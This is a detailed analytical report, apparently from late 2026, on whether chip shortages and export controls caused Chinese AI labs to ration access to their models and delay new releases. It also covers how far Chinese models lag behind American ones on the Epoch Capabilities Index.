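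Huawei also plans to link up to 8,192 of the 950s in one system, over 20 times as many chips as in a CloudMatrix 384. This would ease the traffic problem in very large models, but engineers would have to keep a much larger, completely new machine running. The history of the 910C suggests that labs will need several months, and perhaps a year, before they can rely on such a system for their most important runs.

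### Chip quality, software or supply?

Software was probably the main obstacle in 2025. Huawei completed a large run that year with chips that DeepSeek could not get to work, and in 2026 the Shenzhen engineers almost tripled their output without better hardware. Meituan's success suggests that a rich company with three years of preparation can now complete an entire training run.

Software still slows research on Ascend chips. A lab tests dozens of new designs before a large run, and each may include operations for which nobody has written a fast Ascend routine. Researchers can often try an idea the same day on Nvidia's chips. AI agents are speeding up the work of rewriting routines for Ascends, as Liang predicted, but V4-Pro's attention still performed poorly on them three months after the model's release.

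A lab can mostly make up for Chinese chips' slow arithmetic, small memories and missing number formats by using more chips, as Meituan did with 50,000. Few Chinese labs can get that many. If each of the 16,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei allotted to DeepSeek did as much useful work per day as one of Meituan's chips, DeepSeek would need about four months to repeat the pretraining of LongCat-2.0, with none left over for experiments or customers. Better software or the 950's support for 8-bit floating-point numbers could shorten that considerably.

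The number of chips available now limits well-prepared labs training on Chinese hardware more than software does. Software may matter as much for a lab that still changes its model designs every few weeks, so such a lab has good reason to keep its Nvidia chips for research even when it can get Huawei's.

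## Are Chinese labs rationing access to their models?

Three of China's best-known labs restricted access to their models in 2026, and each blamed a shortage of compute. Z.ai and Moonshot turned away people who wanted to pay, and DeepSeek limited its free chat service from 15 November. American labs have also limited use when demand jumped, so the duration of the limits and what ended them are better evidence about export controls than the limits themselves.

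### How users and researchers compete for the same chips

A lab can switch chips between serving users and running experiments, but a chip can't do both at once. The extra chips a lab keeps for its busiest hours are free for a few hours at night, which is enough time for small experiments but not for a pretraining run that takes weeks. Justin Lin said in January that delivery commitments took up most of the Qwen team's compute.

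Each user also needs more compute than before. An ordinary chatbot answer takes a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and the lab has to compute all of it even if the user reads only the answer. An agent carries out a whole task by itself, calling the model at every step as it plans, searches, writes code, tests it and tries again. 创业邦's *智谱悄悄上架天猫* (2026) puts one such task at hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens.

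The number of users a lab can serve is roughly

users = chips × tokens per chip per second × 86,400 ÷ tokens per user per day,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Take a lab with 20,000 chips that keeps half for research and serves users with the other 10,000. Assume that each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and that the average user takes 20,000 tokens a day.

| | Tokens per user per day | Users served |
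|---|---|---|
| At first | 20,000 | 43.2 million |
| Use per person grows tenfold | 200,000 | 4.3 million |
| The lab also moves its research chips to users | 200,000 | 8.6 million |
| It keeps the research chips and makes serving five times as efficient | 200,000 | 21.6 million |

Without better software, the lab would need 100,000 chips for inference, five times as many as it owns, to keep all 43.2 million users. These figures also assume that usage is constant throughout the day. If load in the busiest hour is twice the average, the lab can serve only half as many users.

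The fivefold gain in the last row comes from Z.ai, which says that its inference cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of 2026, while use of its models has grown more than 40-fold. If cost is a fair measure of compute, Z.ai needed about eight times as much compute to serve its users, despite being five times as efficient. Cheaper chips may account for some of the saving, in which case it needed even more.

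### What the companies limited

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Z.ai | Cut daily sales of new coding subscriptions by 80% | Temporary compute bottleneck |
| 12 February | Z.ai | Raised prices for new subscribers by at least 30% | Rapid growth in users |
| 20 March and 13 April | Alibaba Cloud | Ended sales, then renewals, of its cheapest coding plan | None reported |
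| 24 April | DeepSeek | Priced V4-Pro at up to 12 times V4-Flash and limited its availability | Shortage of high-end compute |
| 19 July | Moonshot | Paused new consumer subscriptions | Demand close to capacity |
| 17 August | DeepSeek | Raised prices, with higher rates at peak hours | None that mentions compute |
| 15 November | DeepSeek | Limited free chats | Insufficient compute |

Z.ai had the longest shortage. Its GLM Coding Plan gives programmers a monthly usage allowance for a fixed fee. After Z.ai released its GLM-4.7 model, users ran into errors and slow responses at peak times, and the company capped new sales to protect existing customers, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026). It raised prices three weeks later (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*).

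GLM-5, released on the same day as the price rise, made the shortage worse. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) describes queues, delays and stuttering, even though Z.ai had expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times. The company publicly asked other firms to supply compute. According to 财联社 (2026), it told investors in September that it had stopped selling the plan because demand had risen tenfold and used up its reserves in about a week.

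Z.ai reopened sales on 31 July. 吕 (2026), in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, reports that the company credited the expansion of its infrastructure and had begun work on a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips. The plan had also become much more expensive, with the middle tier rising from 149 to 538 yuan a month, according to 金融界's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026). That article is machine-written, so its old prices should be treated with some caution. The plan's allowances changed too, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Higher prices would have reduced demand, so the expansion can't be the only reason the sales cap ended.

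By mid-September Z.ai was telling investors that it had enough compute for both rapid growth and research on larger models. It had just raised $5 billion and had good reason to sound confident. Still, the company had complained about compute all year before reversing its position, and it had resumed sales six weeks earlier.

Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its K3 model. It promised all its available compute to existing subscribers in a notice quoted in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). The company planned to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity.

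The Alibaba Cloud case is weak evidence because companies drop cheap plans for many reasons, and 创业邦 doesn't say why this one was dropped. It also reports that Tencent Cloud raised the input price of one of its models by more than 460% in March, but doesn't explain that either.

### DeepSeek's limits in November

DeepSeek told users about its limits through messages in its app and on its website, which cited insufficient compute, but never published a general announcement. 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) quotes one saying that long conversations left idle for 72 hours were no longer supported. For other users, the cut-off was seven days. Another message said that DeepSeek could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file.

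Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also capped each message at about 40,000 characters and set daily quotas, which some people reached in under two hours. The limits were still in force on 20 November, according to 爱范儿's *告别“服务器繁忙”与长对话限制，这几招让你继续畅用DeepSeek* (2026).

差评's *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026) explains why blocking old conversations saves compute. A model has to process the entire conversation again for each new message. DeepSeek avoids most of this work by storing the results of earlier calculations in a cache, but it clears the cache after a few hours to a few days. If someone then sends "hello" in a 200,000-character chat, the model has to process the whole chat from scratch. 差评 calculates that this takes as much compute as 15 to 40 ordinary turns of the same conversation.

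DeepSeek's prices support this. For use of its API, the paid connection through which other software calls a model, DeepSeek charges 30 times as much for input it has to process afresh as for cached input. 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) reports a different theory, that idle chats were occupying scarce chip memory. That is less likely if DeepSeek keeps its cache on disk and clears it within days, as 差评 says.

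DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive for the limits. A day before they appeared, IT之家's *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026) reported that developers had found quota-management code and the name of a possible paid "Coding Plan" on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek had about 130 million monthly users, but nearly all its revenue came from the API, which the new limits didn't affect. If it was planning to charge for chats, it could have used a compute shortage to justify the limits.

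But DeepSeek had no subscription to sell to the users it cut off, some of whom were asking to pay. It also restricted old long chats and large files, which use the most compute, as a company trying to save compute would. DeepSeek could have wanted both to save compute and to make money, since a lab short of chips has good reason to stop offering free use.

Demand had grown. 刘 (2026), in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 15.8 trillion tokens in a mid-September week on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. In the week to 15 November it handled 59.2 trillion. Liang had told investors in May that demand would limit DeepSeek's business revenue before compute did. Six months later, compute was short enough that DeepSeek turned users away, though these were free users.

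DeepSeek's service also had ten faults between 2 October and 15 November that year, according to 南方都市报, including one that lasted more than four hours and affected paying customers too. Software failures can cause outages as easily as a lack of chips can, so the messages to users are much better evidence of a shortage.

### Chinese labs were already rationing in 2024

The problem began before R1. In June 2024 the video platform Kuaishou limited the number of people who could test its video generator, and Moonshot warned users that it might run short of compute at peak times. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) relays a report by The Information that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling business customers with heavy needs to wait. Two years of efficiency gains made each token much cheaper, but the rationing continued because people found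 uses for far more tokens.

### Do American labs ration as much?

American labs have also restricted access to their models. In November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers because a surge in use exceeded its capacity, and reopened sales about a month later. Moonshot's pause in July 2026 closely resembled this one. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting". Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions in August 2025. It blamed a small number of people who ran its coding tool around the clock, shared accounts or resold access, and expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

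The stated causes are therefore much the same in both countries: a popular release, heavy users and too few chips. But the American limits generally ended sooner or affected fewer people. When OpenAI ran short of chips for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it first offered the model only to its $200-a-month subscribers. Altman said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week, and it then extended the model to a cheaper plan. That delivery was probably at least as large as DeepSeek's total stock of 20,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. Z.ai, by contrast, restricted sales on and off for six months and needed billions of dollars in new funding to reopen them.

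This comparison is imperfect because the American examples are mostly from 2025 or earlier, whereas the Chinese ones are from 2026, when agents were using far more tokens. OpenAI was also much richer than Z.ai, and richer companies can end a shortage faster in any country. Demand has strained American suppliers too. According to 创业邦, traffic on OpenAI's platform rose from about 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026.

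### Did export controls cause the rationing?

Moonshot's pause is weak evidence that the controls had an effect. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, accepted that Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge in demand but thought it had more likely failed to foresee K3's popularity (ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, 2026). Few companies anywhere could double their capacity in 48 hours. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, links the pause to China's wider difficulties with AI chips, which could explain why Moonshot had so little spare capacity.

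Z.ai's shortage lasted too long to be only a forecasting mistake. *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, by Liu and Osawa, cites three people with direct knowledge of the company's plans, who blamed both rising demand and US export controls. The company was considering designing its own chip. But it reopened sales after raising $4 billion in July, and its new data centre was to use Chinese chips. A lack of money was therefore probably a large part of the problem, and the controls did not stop Z.ai from expanding once it had raised more. They may still have made the expansion slower and more expensive, since Z.ai would presumably have preferred Nvidia's chips.

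Lack of money is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's limits, because Liang expected in May to have more money than he could spend on chips. 刘 relays reports that the company raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October, a month before it limited chats. New money takes months to turn into working machines, so this timing alone is weak evidence against a lack of money.

DeepSeek's April forecast is more informative. According to Baptista, DeepSeek blamed V4-Pro's high price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year. Instead, DeepSeek raised the price in August. Either Huawei delivered fewer systems than DeepSeek had hoped, or demand grew faster than deliveries.

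If Huawei's deliveries were the problem, the American restrictions on chipmaking tools are partly responsible, and so is Beijing, which, as Capacity notes, had blocked imports of the H20. Of the three cases, DeepSeek's rationing is the best evidence that the controls had an effect, but nobody outside the company knows how many chips it would have bought without the controls.

### Why were prices so low if chips were scarce?

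Chinese models were cheap in 2026 partly because they were cheap to run. Analysts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* say that V4 handles very long texts with 27% of the computation and 10% of the cache memory that its predecessor needed. They also see the discount as a way to get developers used to building on DeepSeek. A company can make money on every token and still have too few chips to meet demand, and in that case low prices worsen the shortage by attracting more use.

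DeepSeek's prices for V4-Pro output went down and then up again:

| Date in 2026 | Yuan per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| April, full price | About 24 |
| May, permanent 75% discount | About 6 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 13.5 |
| From 17 August, peak hours | 27 |

The August prices come from 中国证券报's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026). The April price follows from Baptista's ratio of 12 and V4-Flash's launch price of 2 yuan, which is given in *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release* (Liu, 2026). Liu gives only 12 yuan for V4-Pro's output, which doesn't fit that ratio. V4-Flash's price rose by a similar proportion, from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

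Jiang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek had already announced a peak-hour surcharge in June, a month after its permanent discount set off a price war. Peak hours cover the Chinese working day, from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00. Charging half as much at other times makes sense for a company that has too few chips during the day and spare ones at night. DeepSeek (2026) presented the change as a way for customers to schedule their work more flexibly and didn't mention compute. It may simply have wanted more revenue.

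On 16 November, the day after DeepSeek's limits appeared, TechNode (2026) reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max with lower API prices. The price cut is evidence against a shortage that affects every Chinese company equally. According to Liang, the big internet companies were getting far more of Huawei's new chips than DeepSeek.

### Do open weights move the load elsewhere?

Any company with enough hardware can run an open model such as V4, so some users can go to another host when DeepSeek is full. On the day V4 was released, Tencent Cloud offered it from data centres in China and Singapore, according to WDEZ, a radio station that carries Reuters reports. Hosts outside China can generally use Nvidia's best chips, so they relieve the Chinese shortage. Hosts inside China relieve it less, because they draw on the same limited supply of chips as DeepSeek and help mainly when they have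 idle ones.

Companies other than DeepSeek may therefore have handled part of the growth on OpenRouter, since the marketplace can send requests for an open model to any company that runs it. DeepSeek advised the people it cut off in November to export their conversations and continue them in other apps.

Very large models are harder for other companies to host. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights alone need about 2,800 gigabytes of memory. One copy would fill ten of Nvidia's B300s or 22 of Huawei's 910Cs, so only well-equipped hosts could have taken on Moonshot's customers in July. When customers leave, the original lab also loses revenue that would have helped pay for its next chips.

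## Have chip shortages delayed new models?

A chip shortage has probably slowed the largest Chinese models, but few of the delays blamed on it have happened yet. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K4 isn't late so far, though Reuters reported that it could slip to mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all the compute it rents abroad.

### Slow labs and late labs

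Some of the work on a new model, such as preparing data and writing code, takes about the same time however many chips a lab has. The rest depends on compute. Very roughly,

time between models = fixed work + compute needed ÷ compute available.

Suppose each new model requires 40,000 chip-months of experiments and training, plus two months of work that extra chips can't speed up. With 10,000 chips, a lab can release a model every six months. With 5,000, it needs ten months.

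A lab that has been short of chips for years plans for the shortage, so it will release models slowly but can still meet its release dates. It misses a date only if something goes wrong after it sets the date, for example if a supplier delivers late, a training run fails or the model is worse than expected. Long gaps between releases are therefore better evidence of a lasting shortage than missed dates are.

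### Releases since January 2025

The table lists each lab's models that appear to come from a large new pretraining run. It leaves out most updates, which improve an existing model with much less compute.

| Lab | Model | First release | Parameters | Days since the lab's previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 459 |
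| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | By 12 September 2026 | 552 billion | About 140 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion | |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | 745 billion | 199 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 | Not out by early December 2026 | About 3 trillion | More than 290 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | Not published | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion | 172 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 1 trillion | 200 |
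| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 171 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | 29 January 2025 | Not published | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | 235 billion | 90 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max (preview) | 5 September 2025 | Over 1 trillion | 129 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | 16 February 2026 | 397 billion | 164 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 (preview) | By 29 July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | About 160 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Not published | About 110 |

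Some of these dates are approximate. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published on 29 July, mentions the Qwen3.8 preview but not its exact date. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) includes V4.1-Flash in its digest of the week to 12 September, so the 17 September date in some Chinese reports must be wrong.

Moonshot has been the most regular of the four, releasing a major model about every six months. Alibaba has averaged a little over four months between major models and did not slow down in late 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai have each had one very long gap, and Z.ai's hasn't ended.

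Whether Chinese labs slowed down in the autumn depends on which models one counts, because small models and updates kept coming while the largest models did not. 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) says that Chinese labs updated their models about every two months until the middle of the year, close behind the American leaders, and then went quiet from September. It attributes this to both the funding climate and a shortage of compute. *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026), however, counts 16 new Chinese models in September alone. 财新网 also described slower model development in mid-November, and found labs turning to office software and tools for running agents to keep growing.

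### How do American labs compare?

American labs publish too little about their training to apply the same rule to them. Whole version numbers give a cruder comparison.

| Lab | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 | About 13 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 4, May 2025 | Claude Fable 5, by mid-June 2026 | Under 13 months |
| Google | Gemini 3, November 2025 | Gemini 4, about October 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
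| Moonshot | K2, July 2025 | K3, July 2026 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4, April 2026 | 16 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, April 2025 | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | 18 to 19 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-4, January 2024 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 25 months |

The American intervals are generally shorter, but the intervals depend partly on how companies name their models. Alibaba has the second-longest interval here but the shortest average in the first table. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was a new base model, although its name didn't indicate that.

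Chinese and American labs release numbered updates at almost the same pace. Z.ai released eight versions from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4 in 16 months, or about one every ten weeks, and OpenAI released at least eight from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in 15 months. A lab can keep up this pace with few chips, because an update may need only a few weeks of further training. A chip shortage should mainly affect new base models, and the two longest intervals between them in the first table, DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, are some evidence that it does.

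### DeepSeek's fifteen months

Between R1 and V4, DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. But all of these models were about the same size as V3, which it had finished in 2024.

Most of the reported reasons for the wait, such as the failed run on Huawei's chips, concern R2 and date from the summer of 2025, so they explain little of the wait over the next eight months.

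The final training run accounts for less than half of the interval. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could have pretrained V4-Pro in about 167 days at the same efficiency. That leaves more than nine months for the R2 attempt, experiments with the new design and later training. A chip shortage may have limited the number of experiments too, but outsiders don't know how many DeepSeek wanted to run.

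The timing of chip deliveries is more suggestive of a delay. Most of the 20,000 H-equivalents that Liang described to investors in May 2026 had only just arrived, so DeepSeek probably had fewer than 10,000 for most of V4's development. DeepSeek released V4 at about the time the new chips arrived, and V4.1-Flash followed within five months. Peng reports that V4.1-Flash narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents.

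A chip shortage at DeepSeek would have produced roughly this order of events. But the new chips came too late for V4's pretraining, and at most may have helped DeepSeek finish the model or serve it. V4.1-Flash also takes relatively little compute to train, because it uses 8 to 16 billion parameters per token, against 49 billion for V4-Pro. DeepSeek could probably have trained it on its older chips.

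V4 also came out in stages, which makes the interval hard to measure. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash on 31 July and promised the official V4-Pro soon. The interval is 15 months counting to the April preview and 18 months counting to the first official version.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, is unlikely before 2027. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, cited several industry sources as saying that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek aims to train it on the Ascend 950 in 2027. If the gap between V4 and V5 is as long as the gap between V3 and V4, V5 will arrive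 in August 2027, so a release that summer would not be a slowdown by DeepSeek's own standards.

A week before those reports, 快科技's *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026) guessed at a November release because placeholders for V5 had appeared in DeepSeek's code. Anyone who treated that guess as a target would now consider V5 late.

### GLM-5.5

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the 26 November Reuters report. One source partly blamed tougher American safeguards against distillation. One also said that the remote-access rule could delay the release to early 2027 or later.

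Other reports agree that the release date moved. In October, leaked notes of a call with a Z.ai expert put the release in late October or early November, according to 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026). By 23 November, Z.ai's management expected to release the model in December, according to 吕's *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (2026). GLM-5.5 was still not out on 2 December, when Z.ai made the smaller GLM-5.4 available through its API. By then, GLM-5.5 was about a month late measured from the earliest of these dates, but only a few days late measured from the end of November. The slip into 2027 is a forecast by one anonymous person.

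The remote-access rule is very unlikely to have caused the missed target, because it took effect late in November and gave existing suppliers until February. A model due in November should have finished pretraining weeks earlier. Data-centre owners might have dropped Chinese customers ahead of the rule, but nobody has reported that this happened to Z.ai.

Compute could still have been a problem earlier in the year, because GLM-5.5 is so much larger than GLM-5. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, so by the formula C = 6ND its pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Z.ai hasn't published GLM-5.5's active parameter count. It would be about 90 billion if the model activates the same share of its parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, or 160 billion if it matches GLM-5's share. With 30 trillion tokens, pretraining would then take 1.6 to 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations,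 or roughly 2.4 to 4.2 times as many as GLM-5. On the same chips, a run that took one month for GLM-5 would take between two and a half and four months.

However, Z.ai would have known that before it chose a date. Even a mid-November release would have come nine months after GLM-5, compared with six and a half months between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. Z.ai had therefore planned most of the increase, and a lasting chip shortage may well be the reason, but the extra month or two needs a separate explanation.

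Several things besides distillation could have delayed GLM-5.5. According to the leaked notes, Z.ai had recently solved some training problems and wanted to serve the model on a large scale from the first day, which takes many more chips than finishing it. Z.ai had turned customers away for much of the year, so it had good reason to wait until it could do that. But it told investors in September that it had enough compute for research on larger models. Either that was too optimistic, or something other than chips held up GLM-5.5.

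The forecast of a slip into 2027 is also hard to reconcile with Z.ai's own plans. According to Constantin, the company has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, which the rule on renting American chips doesn't affect. If the rule really can delay GLM-5.5 by months, Z.ai must still depend heavily on chips abroad. Chinese chips may not be an easy substitute for a model this large. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that China Telecom recently trained a model entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips, but that model has 285 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.5.

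### Does GLM-5.4 count?

Z.ai did release a flagship in November, GLM-5.4. According to 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, Z.ai announced the model on the 23rd and said it matched models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. GLM-5.4 has a little over 700 billion. It is Z.ai's first flagship with a looped design, which passes text through the same layers more than once. Each pass requires computation, but reusing layers avoids the extra memory that additional layers would need.

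Early testers preferred GLM-5.4 to Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, according to 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026). IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reports that Z.ai charges no more for GLM-5.4 than for its predecessor.

If Z.ai had called this model GLM-5.5, it would have met its November target and no one would have reported a delay. Customers got a better model roughly on schedule, though it came nearly 100 days after Z.ai's previous release, compared with an average gap of about 70 days. They didn't get the model four times as large, so the delay matters most to people who think size will determine how good Chinese models become.

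### Kimi K4

Moonshot trains its models on compute rented abroad, so it is more exposed to the remote-access rule than Z.ai. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3. With them, Moonshot kept to its six-month release cycle and produced the largest open model in the world. In July, Moonshot was already looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for K4, which it planned to make much larger, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

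Reuters reported that the interval between Moonshot's major models could grow from six months to twelve or more if the company lost all its overseas compute. Six months after K3 is mid-January 2027, and twelve months after is mid-July, which fits the forecast of K4 in mid-2027. K4 was therefore not late in early December 2026, even by the six-month interval. Moonshot had also released an update, K3.1 Pro, in October.

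The forecast suggests roughly how much Moonshot relies on foreign chips. If its whole six-month cycle depends on compute, losing half of that compute would double the interval to twelve months. If two of the six months are fixed work, the other four would have to stretch to ten, which would mean losing 60% of its compute. Both shares would be somewhat lower if the forecast also allows for K4 being larger than K3.

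A complete cut-off is the worst case, though, because the rule allows for licences and exempts small data centres. Moonshot has also stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also covers European data centres, so renting there would help only if Moonshot found suppliers who could get licences, or if it spread its work across small sites.

If K4 comes out in January or February 2027, its timing will be weak evidence about the rule's effect, since Moonshot could have done most of the training before the February deadline. The model after K4 would be a better test. If K4 is delayed past the spring, the forecast will look much stronger, provided that Moonshot lost chips and the delay wasn't caused by problems with a bigger model.

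### Weaker instead of later

A lab short of chips can also release on time and accept a worse model. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, seems to have done this with its M4 model. According to Chi and Xu, its founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 only 50 out of 100 at an event in Shanghai on 6 December and said that limited compute had been the biggest constraint in building it. Yan also promised a stronger version soon, so the low score partly served to promote it, but founders seldom criticize a product at its launch.

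Yan claimed that M4 was 55 times as efficient as MiniMax's system had been two months earlier. Even a fraction of that gain would be impressive, but MiniMax was still short of compute afterwards. M4 doesn't appear in any count of delayed models. Release dates therefore show only part of a shortage's effect, and they will make it look smallest at labs that insist on keeping to a schedule.

### Labs with plenty of chips are late too

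OpenAI postponed GPT-5 by a few months in April 2025. Sam Altman said that combining its parts was harder than expected and that the company wanted enough capacity to meet demand. That month Meta, which had one of the world's largest stocks of Nvidia chips, announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about 2 trillion parameters, but then delayed it and moved on to other models. In early December 2026 the Chinese site TMTPost reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model because of safety concerns.

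Very large models are hard to train anywhere, and given this record, one missed target at Z.ai would be unremarkable if nobody had mentioned chips. Most English and German reports of delays to GLM-5.5 and K4 also trace back to Reuters and The Information, which relied on a handful of anonymous sources. Some of these sources may want Washington to think the rule is working, or Beijing to think their company needs help.

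### What would point to a common cause?

If chip shortages are causing the delays, labs that rent compute abroad should fall behind schedule after February 2027, while labs with large chip stocks of their own should not. Alibaba, one of the companies Liang described as better supplied, already fits this pattern because it released Qwen4-Max in the same month that Z.ai missed its target. But this is weak evidence, since Alibaba is only one company and also has more staff and money.

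If chip shortages are delaying Chinese models, large new base models should be delayed more than updates, and this seems to have happened since September. If American labs had slowed down at the same time, the cause might be a technical obstacle that everyone faces, but they did not. Xinhua's review of November lists new models from both OpenAI and Google.

Safeguards against distillation are harder to rule out, because they became stricter at about the same time and affect some of the same labs. American companies have accused Z.ai and Moonshot of distillation. The stage at which a model falls behind would help distinguish the two causes. A lab mainly uses a stronger model's answers in the later stages of training, whereas a chip shortage should first delay pretraining and the experiments before it. If Z.ai finished pretraining GLM-5.5 on time and then struggled to make it good enough, the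 safeguards are a more plausible cause than the chip shortage. If pretraining ended late, the chip shortage or the training problems in the leaked notes are more likely. Z.ai has not published the date pretraining ended.

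## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the lag measured?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. Estimates for individual models run from six weeks to eight months, depending on the tests and on how the evaluator converts scores into time. The lag in months is probably a little shorter than in 2025, but American models now improve faster, so each month of lag means a bigger difference in ability.

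### From scores to months

A capability lag is the time between the dates when a US model and a Chinese model first reached the same score. The lag at any single score is erratic because models improve in jumps, so averaging the lag across many scores is better.

The score should also cover more than one kind of task. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design, which scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope that sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical fit then picks the values that best predict all the observed results:

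expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150 points.

The table uses scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to June 2026. The score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (155.5) is preliminary, and scaling01 calculated it from benchmark results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot.

| Index score | First US model to reach it | First Chinese model to reach it | Lag in months |
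|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 |
| 152 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| 155 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

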